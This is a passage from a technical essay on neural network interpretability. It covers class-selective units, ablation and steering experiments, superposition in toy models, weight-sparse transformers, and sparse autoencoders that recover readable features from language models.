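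This prediction is the best evidence in the exchange that a unit's interpretation can indicate its causal role. An observer who has correctly labelled a unit "bed" can make a sensible guess about which classes the network would get wrong without it. This doesn't follow from Thorpe's criterion, and the classifier still failed for most units.

### Training a network to be less selective

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, thought that both studies had relied too much on ablation. Removing a unit from a finished network only tests a network that learned its task with the unit present. It can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. They therefore changed the quantity that training minimises:

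$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha \times \text{mean class selectivity}.$$

A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. They left out the output layer, which has to be selective for classes.

Penalising selectivity improved the accuracy of ResNet18 trained on a reduced version of ImageNet. At the best setting, mean selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. When selectivity was reduced to 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only around 2 percentage points. Rewarding selectivity reduced ResNet18's accuracy even at the smallest setting tested, and at a high setting accuracy fell to about 25%.

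The networks might have moved their selectivity to combinations of units, where the penalty wouldn't detect it. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted sums of units that were most selective for a class. These sums also became less selective as the penalty increased, although they changed little in the last two convolutional layers.

The study shows that image classifiers don't need much class selectivity. That is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' result, because one network may depend on its bed unit even if another can learn the same task without one. The study doesn't show that networks don't need interpretable units, because a network could reduce its class selectivity by developing units like A, which respond to an attribute that many classes share.

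Selectivity may matter more while a network is learning. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) concludes that class selectivity is important during the first epochs (passes through the training data). *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) separates learning from use. Removing neurons and retraining the model tests whether it needs them to learn something, while removing them without retraining tests whether it uses them. Without retraining, removing neurons linked to the "agent" of a sentence (whoever does the action) lowered performance by 9.4% in GPT-2 Small but only 0.8% in the larger GPT-2 Medium.

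### Steering a neuron

An investigator can also change a neuron's activity to see whether the model's behaviour changes as the label suggests. Arora and colleagues did this with a neuron in Llama that is active for the word "is" in sentences about state capitals. By scaling its activity between zero and twice its normal value, they could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from Austin to Texas, in most of their examples. This fits the label well, since the model still identified the right state but no longer gave its capital. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) describes a similar method that controls a model's investment bias by adding a constant to one neuron's activity at every token.

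Steering shows that a neuron can influence an answer, but not that it normally determines it. A large enough change to the neuron's activity may produce effects that never occur in ordinary use, as may ablating a unit to an unnatural value. Yavuz avoided this problem in three small models by copying 12 neurons' activities from a related question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", into a two-step question whose answer was Scar. The models then answered "Simba".

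He repeated this with other two-step questions. In 28 cases, the copied activities made the model prefer the intermediate answer, and in eight of these a single neuron was enough. But in 17 of the 28, either of two non-overlapping sets of neurons was enough. Part of the effect was just disruption, since activities copied from unrelated questions also weakened the right answer.

Removing neurons can nevertheless affect mainly one type of task. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) replaced the activities of the 0.1% of neurons most important for a given task. Doing this for language tasks disrupted other language tasks by 20.4%, and tasks in other areas by less than 0.5%. This is some evidence that different neurons serve different kinds of task, but "language" is a much broader category than the word "time".

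### Should a local unit have to do something?

There is a good case for including causal role in the definition of a local code. Without it, an observer could catalogue interpretable units that have no effect on what the network does. Someone who wants to know that a model won't deceive people needs to find the units that would produce the deception, not just units that accompany it.

Ahmad and colleagues picked out neurons and other components whose output weights promoted or suppressed words for truth or falsity. Some of these had no measurable effect on the model's verdict, and others worked against it, so anyone who inferred their role from those words would have misunderstood how the model reached its answer. If Plaut and McClelland are right that Bowers used "codes for" to mean where the knowledge is, his idea of local coding also seems to require more than a response we can interpret.

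A unit's importance depends on what else is in the network. Suppose a network has one red unit and can't recognise red without it. If an engineer adds an identical copy, the original unit keeps the same responses and connections, but deleting it no longer does any harm. If a local unit had to be necessary, adding a spare would make the code less local, which seems wrong. A weaker rule could require only that the unit contributes to some behaviour, but then somebody has to choose the behaviour. The bed unit, for example, hardly affects overall accuracy but matters a lot for bedrooms.

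*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) defends interpreting units that fail the ablation test. Its example is a unit that distinguishes function words, such as "the", from content words, such as "table". Removing the unit barely changed the model's predictions, which the paper attributes to other units carrying the same feature. It concludes that the unit's activity is still "faithful evidence that a causally-used feature is active", and that the right test is to remove the feature from all the units that carry it at once.

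It therefore seems better to keep Thorpe's definition and test separately whether the network depends on a unit. For the ten red units, that means removing all ten together.

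## Why does training produce units that can be interpreted, or units that cannot?

A network that uses ten units to represent red has units to spare, but most trained networks probably have many more things worth representing than they have units. Such a network can use composition, which builds each object from independent attributes, or superposition, in which features share units. Olah argued in 2023 that people call both "distributed".

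Sorted this way, Thorpe's four codes for coloured shapes form a grid instead of a scale:

| | No superposition | Superposition |
|---|---|---|
| **No composition** | local | high-distributed |
| **Composition** | semi-local | semi-distributed |

An observer could label single units in the two codes without superposition, but not in the others, so composition alone doesn't make a unit harder to read. The main question is why training makes features share units in some cases and not in others.

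### How many features fit into four units?

Four on-off units have 16 possible patterns, and the number of features they can represent depends on whether the features can occur together. If $n$ yes-or-no features can occur in any combination, there are $2^n$ combinations and each needs its own pattern, so four units can represent only four features. If exactly one feature is present at a time, the same units can represent 16.

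Many real cases lie somewhere between. If at most $k$ of $n$ features occur at once, $m$ units have enough patterns when

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j} \le 2^m.$$

Four on-off units can form 16 patterns, exactly enough to represent five features when at most two occur at once ($1 + 5 + 10 = 16$). Twenty units can represent 20 features that combine freely, 1,447 that occur at most two at a time, or more than a million that never occur together.

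People sometimes credit distributed codes with both generalising to new combinations and representing more features than there are units. Olah attributes the first benefit to composition and the second to superposition, so a network that gets more of one will usually get less of the other.

### What can the next layer pick out?

Having enough patterns helps only if later units can use them. A simple later unit adds up weighted activities and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Such a unit might need to select any of $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ sets of coloured shapes.

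A later unit can select any set of stimuli from the local code by giving a weight of 1 to each unit whose stimulus is in the set and 0 to the rest. The semi-local code is more restrictive. Suppose a later unit should respond to black circles and red triangles but not to black triangles or red circles. The first two stimuli together activate the units for black, red, circle and triangle, and so do the other two, so the weighted totals for the two pairs are equal. The first pair therefore can't both be above the threshold while the second pair are both below it.

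With two on-off units, a threshold unit can select 14 of the 16 possible sets of patterns, missing only the exclusive-or and its opposite. With three units it can select 104 of 256, and with four units 1,882 of 65,536, or less than 3%. Here are the counts for the codes, using the version of the semi-distributed code with two units for colour and two for shape:

| Code | Units | Sets that a threshold unit can select | Colours and shapes among them |
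|---|---|---|---|
| local | 16 | 65,536 | 8 of 8 |
| semi-local | 8 | 6,902 | 8 of 8 |
| semi-distributed (trimmed) | 4 | 1,882 | 8 of 8 |
| high-distributed | 4 | 1,882 | 0 of 8 |

The last two codes use the same 16 patterns, so they allow the same number of sets. But in the high-distributed code, each unit is active for half of the red stimuli and half of the others. Any weighted total therefore has the same average for red stimuli as for the rest, and no threshold can separate them. The same is true of the other three colours and all four shapes.

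This pushes training away from the high-distributed code whenever later layers use the colour, even though that code is as compact as possible. But it doesn't favour single units that mean "green", since a later unit can add up A and B just as easily.

### When sharing pays

*Toy Models of Superposition* describes small networks that had to choose whether features should share. Each network squeezed $n$ features into a smaller number of hidden values, $m$, and tried to recover them:

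$$\mathbf{h} = W\mathbf{x}, \qquad \mathbf{x}' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that represents feature $i$ in the hidden space. Each feature is absent (0) with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimised

$$L = \sum_{\mathbf{x}} \sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2,$$

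where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$.

With five features and two hidden dimensions, which features the network stored, and how, depended on how often they occurred. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and left out the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, and their directions formed a pentagon.

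A version without ReLU always kept the two most important features and dropped the rest. The loss for this linear version is roughly

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i(1-\|W_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} I_j (W_j \cdot W_i)^2.$$

The first term is the loss from leaving features out. The second is the loss from *interference*, the false activity that one feature causes in another when their directions aren't at right angles. In the linear version, including an extra feature always adds at least as much loss through interference as it removes from the first term. ReLU changes this because it sets negative interference to zero, and a negative bias can remove small amounts of positive interference too.

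The smallest case has two features and one hidden unit. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose each feature is either 0 or 1, is present with probability $p$, and occurs independently of the other. The first has importance 1, the second has importance $r$ (no more than 1), and the network has no bias. If the unit represents only the first feature, the network loses the second whenever it occurs, and the average loss is $pr$. If the unit's activity is positive for the first feature and negative for the second, the network recovers either one when it occurs alone. When both occur they cancel out, and the average loss is $p^2(1+r)$. Sharing is therefore better when

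$$p < \frac{r}{1+r}.$$

For two equally important features, sharing is better if each is present less than half the time. If the second is a tenth as important, it has to be present less than about 9% of the time.

This calculation compares only two arrangements. The researchers also trained ten networks for each of many combinations of sparsity and relative importance. The change from ignoring the second feature to sharing the unit looked abrupt, like a phase change in physics.

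An observer could read the shared unit quite well. A positive value means the first feature is active and a negative value means the second is, although zero could mean neither or both. The units in the pentagon are harder to read. If the first feature lies along a unit's axis, the five features, each active alone at full strength, give that unit activities of 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. An activity of 0.31 could therefore mean either of two features at full strength, or the first feature at about a third of its strength.

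Giving such a network more units doesn't necessarily reduce the crowding. When there were far more features than dimensions, doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features the network learned. Something similar may explain why Zimmermann and colleagues found that units in larger image networks were no easier to interpret.

The toy networks show that training can produce superposition. Establishing how much occurs in a real network is harder, because nobody has a list of its features. The paper tentatively defines a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, and describes this definition as slightly circular.

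### Distributed without superposition

Units can be unreadable even when features don't outnumber them. The earlier 45-degree rotation made the red and square units unreadable without adding any features. Olah calls this a trivial sense of "distributed", because the rotation doesn't change the geometry of the code. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists rotation as one of three ways a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition.

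A code may fail Thorpe's test because it has too many features for its units, or only because its features don't line up with individual units. Thorpe's observer can't interpret the units in either case.

When a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, training can favor features that line up with single units. Suppose one unit represents red and another represents square, and the red unit has a stray activity of 0.2 whenever certain other features are present. A bias of −0.2 followed by ReLU removes this activity without affecting the square unit. If red and square are both spread over two units, a cutoff on either unit changes both features. The advantage of filtering features separately encourages alignment but can't guarantee it, and if there are more features than units, some features can't have a unit to themselves.

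A transformer's residual stream has no such step, but training apparently still gives it special axes. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a model with 200 million parameters and found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer sometimes took extreme values. If the axes were arbitrary, a strong feature would normally spread thinly over all the coordinates.

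Elhage and colleagues replaced the normalisation step with one that treats all directions alike, and the extreme values remained. They then trained models with random rotations between the residual stream and the layers that read from it and write to it. These models performed as well as the original. The extreme values disappeared from the stream, but when every layer used the same rotation, they remained in the coordinates where the layers did their calculations. The researchers therefore thought the special axes were a side effect of training that the model didn't need.

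They mainly suspected Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales the update to each weight separately. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 0.1), then early in training Adam moves both by about the same amount, roughly (1, 1) in some unit. If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, apply Adam's update, and rotate back, the move is about (1.41, 0) instead. As *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains, plain gradient descent would give the same result either way. The 2023 experiments didn't test plain gradient descent, so they couldn't confirm that Adam was the cause.

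McCann (2026) reports an apparently opposite finding in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*. The residual streams of small, independently trained models differed by an essentially random rotation, and a single rotation for each pair of models was enough to map features from one to the other. The findings may be compatible if training gives a few coordinates extreme values and leaves most features in arbitrary directions. An extreme value also doesn't make a coordinate interpretable.

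### Several words at once

Features in the toy networks shared dimensions when they rarely occurred together. In short-term memory, however, someone remembering a list has to keep several words active at once. If the words share units, their combined pattern can be ambiguous, as it was for two coloured shapes seen together. Psychologists call this ambiguity the *superposition catastrophe*, where "superposition" means adding whole patterns of activity together.

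The four-unit code for household objects cannot distinguish some pairs of objects. Adding the patterns for the cup and the leaf gives 1111, as does adding those for the key and the drum, or the shoe and the lamp. In the six-unit local code, all fifteen pairs have different patterns.

Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014), in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations*, argued that this could explain why some neurons in the cortex are so selective. They trained a recurrent network, one whose hidden units also receive their own earlier activity, to hold several words at once. Martin (2021) describes the design in *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis from Bowers's university. Each word had three letters from an alphabet of 30. The network had 200 hidden units. It received a list of one, three, five or seven words, then had to activate the output units for all of them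 at once. The researchers called a hidden unit local for a word if its response to that word differed from its response to every other word by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1.

With a vocabulary of 30 words, the number of local units grew as the lists got longer and as the input patterns for different words overlapped more. In the hardest condition, an average of 21 of the 30 words each had at least one unit that coded selectively for that word.

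With 300 words, there were more words than hidden units, and no word had its own unit. Instead, units came to stand for letters. By the same 0.5 standard, the network had no letter units when it saw one word at a time, an average of six with lists of three words, and 28 with lists of five or seven.

Longer lists and larger vocabularies increase the number of combinations the network has to tell apart. If order doesn't matter, seven words from a vocabulary of 30 make about 2 million possible lists, while seven from a vocabulary of 300 make about 40 trillion.

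Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, separated the effects of list length and vocabulary. This time the network had to recall the words in order. They trained it on either 30 or 300 words, presented singly or in lists of up to nine. Using a looser standard of 0.1, they found selective units only when the network learned lists from the large vocabulary. These 33 units covered 23 of the 30 letters. One unit was active for every word that contained K and nearly silent for every other word.

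Having to hold several words at once wasn't enough to produce local units. The network trained on lists from the small vocabulary could recall them using a distributed code, but it failed badly on words it hadn't seen. Bowers and colleagues think it had learned to resolve ambiguous blends by favouring familiar words. When they trained it on the same 30 words one at a time, it got 81% of new words right. The network with letter units, trained on lists from the large vocabulary, recalled new words very well.

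They took this as evidence that local codes can support generalisation, which researchers usually attribute to distributed codes. But these units, like the letter units in McClelland and Rumelhart's model, are local only relative to letters. The codes for similar words still overlap because the words share letters, so we would expect this kind of composition to generalise.

### Doubts about the memory explanation

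Martin makes two criticisms of the 2014 study. The researchers trained the network on lists but measured its units with one word at a time, so a unit for N might respond to something else when N appeared later in a list. The network also correctly recalled only about 20% of the seven-word lists from the large vocabulary, so local units hadn't solved the problem in the hardest condition.

More seriously, Martin could not reproduce the main effect with recurrent networks, where greater potential for ambiguous blends did not produce more highly selective units. The effect may therefore depend on details of the training, and it supports a general explanation of selective neurons less strongly than the 2014 results suggest.

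Martin's other experiments point to a different cause. One added four bright pixels to images of handwritten digits, in a position that identified the digit. Without these marks, the units' average informedness for their best digit was 0.52. It rose to 0.60 when five of the ten digits had marks, but only to 0.55 when all ten did. The digits with marks had more selective units than those without. This fits an earlier result from Gale and colleagues, whose networks lost their local units as the block of ones shared by the inputs in each class became less reliable. A unit seems more likely to become selective if the input contains one simple, reliable sign of the class.

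The unit's own threshold can matter too. Masquelier and Kheradpisheh simulated a single neuron that learned to recognise repeated patterns of spikes in its input by strengthening or weakening connections according to the timing of the spikes. Earlier simulations with high thresholds had produced neurons that responded to one pattern. With a low threshold that adapted during learning, one neuron learned about 40 unrelated patterns and stopped responding to random input. It was good at detecting that one of these patterns was present, but an observer would need other neurons to identify which one. Their theory covers single neurons and feedforward networks, so it doesn't apply to the recurrent networks in the memory studies.

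### Why both pressures can be real

The toy networks learned to share units between features and Bowers's networks learned to use separate ones, but the experiments changed different conditions. *Toy Models of Superposition* made features rarer, so fewer occurred at once, while the memory studies made the lists longer, so more words were active at once. Both results are consistent with the two-feature calculation, in which sharing does harm only when both features occur. Features that rarely occur together can share units with little harm, but a network needs separate units for features it must hold at the same time.

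The networks also had different options when they had too few units. A toy network with too many common features could drop the least important ones. The memory network couldn't drop a word without getting the list wrong, and it couldn't give each of the 300 words its own unit. But it could represent the words as combinations of letters, because 30 letters were enough to build all of them. This wouldn't have been possible if the words had been arbitrary patterns with nothing in common.

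This may help explain the mixture Gurnee and colleagues found in language models. "Social security" appears at very few tokens and hardly ever with another compound word, and the neurons that detect it also respond to many unrelated phrases. French can last for a whole passage, alongside hundreds of other features, and it affects nearly every prediction the model makes, so a neuron that represented both French and something else would cause interference more often. None of these studies tested this explanation on a language model, but the toy calculation would lead us to expect it.

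### Training for interpretable units

If training conditions affect whether features share units, a developer can try to choose conditions that discourage sharing. One way is to limit how many neurons can be active, as in the sparse transformer described earlier. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited the number of connections instead.

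Gao's team at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, which left only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron could then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, so spreading a concept over many coordinates would use up scarce connections. The sparsity also makes the axes of the residual stream special, unlike those in an ordinary transformer, because rotating a matrix that is mostly zeros removes most of the zeros.

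The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of components that could do it while every other component was held at its average activity. These sets were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the selected components severely damaged performance on the task.

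In the quotation-mark task, one neuron was active for either kind of opening mark. A second neuron's activity was positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head used the first neuron to find the opening mark and copied the second neuron's activity to the end of the string. An observer could interpret either neuron without looking at the other.

Another circuit measured how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model use too few closing brackets. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Predicting a new error is better evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than finding a label that fits the examples.

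These are encouraging cases, but the researchers picked three tasks for close study because they looked simple, and each circuit took about a day of a researcher's work. The 16-fold difference is in circuit size, which Gao and colleagues describe as only a proxy for interpretability. When they checked the components of the quotation-mark circuit on all kinds of training text, only some had exactly one meaning.

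*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of units. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models. Such explanations would help trace how one unit affects another, which a label for a unit's activity can't show.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Making a model sparser with the total number of weights fixed gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making it wider with the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think weight-sparse models will probably never match the most capable dense ones. They would like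 to build interpretable models up to about the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

Even so, in the more complex tasks, concepts were spread over several components that also had other functions, though much less than in a dense model. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition among small groups of units may be useful to a model. It is also possible that their models were too narrow, and needed to be millions of units wide rather than thousands.

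## Can a distributed code be made local by choosing different units?

Gao and colleagues changed how a network trains so that its neurons would be easier to read. An observer can also leave the network unchanged and read combinations of neurons instead of single ones. In the four-unit code for household objects, no single unit stood for the cup, but the sum of units 1 and 2 was higher for the cup than for any other object. The observer can compute this sum, which defines a direction in the space of the units' activities. If the observer treats each such direction as a unit with its own activity value, a code that is distributed over neurons might be local over directions.

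### Three features in two neurons

Suppose two neurons represent three features of a text: Arabic script, DNA sequences, and base64 (computer data written as letters and digits). Normally only one is present at a time.

| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Arabic unit | DNA unit | Base64 unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DNA | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| base64 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |

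If neuron 1 is active, the text could be Arabic or base64, and if neuron 2 is active, it could be DNA or base64. The code is therefore distributed by Thorpe's criterion. The last three columns are new units that the observer calculates from the neurons' activities $n_1$ and $n_2$:

$$f_{\text{Arabic}} = \text{ReLU}(n_1 - n_2), \quad f_{\text{DNA}} = \text{ReLU}(n_2 - n_1), \quad f_{\text{base64}} = \sqrt{2}\,\text{ReLU}(n_1 + n_2 - 1).$$

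Each new unit is active for only one feature, so an observer who sees just one active unit can tell which feature the text contains.

This works only if no two of the features occur in the same input. An Arabic article that quotes a DNA sequence would activate both neurons. The base64 unit would then be active and the other two silent, so the observer would be wrong about all three features.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds the directions

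In this example we knew the features in advance. In a real network the observer usually has no such list, and the usual tool for finding directions without one is the *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second network, trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder turns the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into the activities $f_i$ of the learned units, and its decoder uses them to rebuild the vector:

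$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i \mathbf{d}_i.$$

Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a direction of length 1, and there are usually many more directions than neurons. Training minimises

$$L = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i,$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty on activity. Without the fixed length, the autoencoder could dodge the penalty by halving every activity and doubling every direction.

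The penalty makes the learned units differ from the neurons. In the two-neuron example, an autoencoder with two units could copy the neurons and rebuild every vector perfectly. Its total activity would be 1 for Arabic, 1 for DNA and 2 for base64, or 1.33 on average if the three are equally common. The three units in the table also rebuild every vector perfectly, but their average total is 1.14, because the total for base64 is only 1.41. Training would therefore favor the three readable units.

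They would also have the lower penalty for the article with both Arabic and DNA, because describing that text correctly would give a penalty of 2, while calling it base64 gives 1.41.

### When can the features be recovered?

How often this kind of mistake happens depends on how many features are active together. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, take the relevant theory from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing. Suppose there are $N$ possible features, at most $K$ are active at once, and the network represents them as a linear sum in $M$ neurons. Recovery is then possible with high probability if

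$$M > O\!\left(K \log\frac{N}{K}\right).$$

If the constant factor in the $O$ is taken to be 1, 100,000 features need about 170 neurons when 20 are active at a time, and about 690 when 100 are. A layer of 512 neurons would be big enough for the first case but not the second.

That theory assumes that the observer already knows which direction belongs to each feature. A sparse autoencoder also has to learn the directions, and its encoder infers which features are active using only one weighted sum and one ReLU per unit. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that such an encoder is too simple for optimal recovery, and report that more powerful encoders recover features better. They also cite a theorem that classifiers represent the variables behind their data linearly, which would justify the assumption of a linear sum. However, the theorem assumes as many neurons as variables, so it does not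 cover superposition.

Nobody can check the features recovered from a language model against the true ones, so Klindt and colleagues use interpretability as a stand-in for correctness. They assume that true features are more interpretable than mixtures of them. This assumption is natural, but under it a network would score badly if people had no concept for its true features.

The general approach is older than sparse autoencoders. Klindt and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Murphy and others that applied sparse coding to word vectors. The sparse vectors scored 92% precision on a test of interpretability, compared with 46% for an older method that wasn't sparse.

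### Rating features and neurons blind

The best-known demonstration in a language model is Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study of a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. The researchers had first tried to make the neurons readable by training models in which very few could be active at once, in the extreme case only one, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things.

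They explain this with a neuron that is either on or off and four equally common contexts, each followed by its own word. If the neuron responds to one context, the model predicts that context's word perfectly and guesses among three words otherwise, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron responds to two contexts, the model always has two words to choose between, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. (The sparse transformers of 2025 and 2026 got further than this argument might suggest.)

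Bricken and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion of the model's activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 units, and concentrated on one with 4,096. One author rated a sample of learned units and neurons without knowing which were which. He saw examples from each one's whole range of activity, to avoid the bias of looking only at the strongest. He scored 412 intervals of activity from 162 units and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median for the learned units' intervals was 12, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

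Ratings from one person who helped write the paper are weak evidence, even if he was blind to the answers, but two automated tests supported his ratings. In one, Anthropic's Claude used a unit's description to judge which next words the unit would promote. Claude was right 74% of the time for learned units and 58% for neurons, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The Arabic unit is an example of a good case. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training text but 81% of the tokens that activate this unit. That share is only 25% when the unit is barely active and 98% when its activity is above 5. The neuron that correlates best with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. The unit's direction isn't close to any one neuron either, since 27 neurons have a weight of at least 0.1 in it.

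Some of the improvement may not come from the size of the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that learned directions scored better than its baselines even when there were fewer directions than dimensions. It also found that the axes of the residual stream were no more interpretable than random directions, as expected when the architecture gives the axes no special role. By contrast, Bau and colleagues found that rotating AlexNet's neurons made them much harder to interpret.

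### Testing people on images

Larger tests with people came from vision research. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, recruited 481 participants for three experiments on two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. In a task much like that of Zimmermann and colleagues, participants saw strongly activating images and contrasting ones, then chose which of two new images belonged with the strongly activating group. Half of the conditions used neurons and half used learned directions.

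Colin and colleagues found the directions with non-negative matrix factorisation rather than a sparse autoencoder. This method approximates a table of activations $A$ by a product $ZD^{T}$ in which no entry of $Z$ or $D$ is negative. The columns of $D$ are the directions and $Z$ gives their activities. For each of 80 neurons per network, they took the 300 images that activated it most, learned ten directions from its layer's activity on those images, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest for comparison with that neuron.

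| Experiment | Neurons | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, contrasting images from similar categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, contrasting images from similar categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The similar categories were meant to prevent a shortcut. If all the contrasting images show monkeys and the others don't, a participant can choose the picture without a monkey and never notice the pattern. Colin and colleagues admit that this control only partly worked.

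Guessing would give 50%, so people already did fairly well with neurons, and they made between a fifth and two-fifths fewer mistakes with learned directions. The gap is much smaller than the one between 0 and 12 in the language model. Image networks may have more readable neurons. But the participants also saw only strongly activating images, chosen from the top 150, and a neuron with several meanings can seem to have only one when judged by those images.

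The comparison between networks also depended on the choice of units. Participants found ResNet50's directions easier to interpret than VGG16's, but there was no significant difference between the two networks' neurons. ResNet50's directions were spread over slightly more neurons, which Colin and colleagues take as a sign of more superposition. If they are right, comparisons like Zimmermann's, which tested only neurons, partly measured how well each network's features lined up with its neurons.

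In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) later asked people to predict where in a new image a sparse autoencoder's feature would be active. People did consistently worse with features from self-supervised models, which learn without category labels, and foundation models, which learn from very broad data, than with features from supervised classifiers. Changing the units evidently doesn't make every network equally readable.

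### Is the new code local in Thorpe's sense?

An observer who sees that the Arabic unit's activity is 6 can conclude that the text is Arabic without looking at any other learned unit, as Thorpe's criterion requires. But the neurons haven't changed, and calculating the Arabic unit's activity requires reading all 512 of them. So the same network has a code that is distributed over neurons and at least partly local over learned units. When we call a code local, we therefore have to specify the units as well as the entities they represent.

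Allowing different units could make the criterion too easy to satisfy. If any calculation on the neurons counts as a unit, every code that an observer can decode is local. For the exclusive-or pair P and Q, we could define a third "unit" that works out the colour from both. Sparse autoencoders allow less freedom, because each unit is one weighted sum and a cutoff, and nobody specifies in advance which concepts the units should represent.

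Even so, the learned units depend on choices made by the observer, such as the size of the dictionary. In the smallest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained, with 512 units, one unit responded to base64 strings. The dictionary with 4,096 units had three base64 units, one of which responded to single digits within the strings, and the dictionary with 16,384 had many more. The researchers call this *feature splitting*. One of their larger dictionaries had over a hundred units that mainly responded to "the" in different contexts.

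Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would yield an ideal set of features, many of them in clusters of similar features, and that a smaller dictionary summarizes this set with one unit per cluster. This is plausible for base64, since the directions of the split units lie close together. But they also found units that merged between one dictionary size and the next, so the larger dictionaries don't just subdivide the units of the smaller ones. I don't think splitting alone makes a unit fail Thorpe's test, because a unit for base64 digits is as easy to interpret as a unit for base64. But splitting does mean that the number of features in a layer depends on which dictionary is chosen.

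A bigger problem is that a general unit can be inactive where a more specific one is active. In a random sample of text, the Arabic unit missed five instances of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), and a different Arabic unit was active at exactly those places. The penalty on activity can cause this. If "al-" activates a direction for Arabic and another direction at right angles to it, two separate units have a total activity of 2, while one unit pointing midway between them needs only 1.41. The autoencoder therefore reduces total activity by keeping the general unit inactive. Researchers call this *absorption*, and Arora and colleagues list it with splitting among the reasons learned units can still be polysemantic.

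Absorption mainly affects how Thorpe's observer interprets a silent unit. An active Arabic unit still indicates Arabic, but when it is silent, the observer has to check the more specific units before ruling Arabic out. Interpreting the Arabic unit therefore depends on other units, though less than with the two neurons, where even activity was ambiguous.

The dictionary also misses some of the activity that the model uses for prediction. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the neurons' activities with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer normally provides. With their largest dictionary, it kept 94.5%. A catalogue of the learned units would therefore be incomplete even if every label were right. The researchers warn that these percentages may overstate the method's success, because each further gain may need many more rare features.

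### Readable features from a random network

A sparse autoencoder may find readable units that the network did not learn. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 units per autoencoder, then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the right ones.

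In many settings, the units from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones, especially in the larger models. Only a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared scored near chance.

The control suggests why random networks do so well. Words are already sparse features, since each token is one word out of tens of thousands. If a word always gets the same vector, a random network can preserve much of that sparse structure, and the autoencoder can recover it. Heap and colleagues give this as one possible explanation, and also suggest that the random network itself may make the activity sparser.

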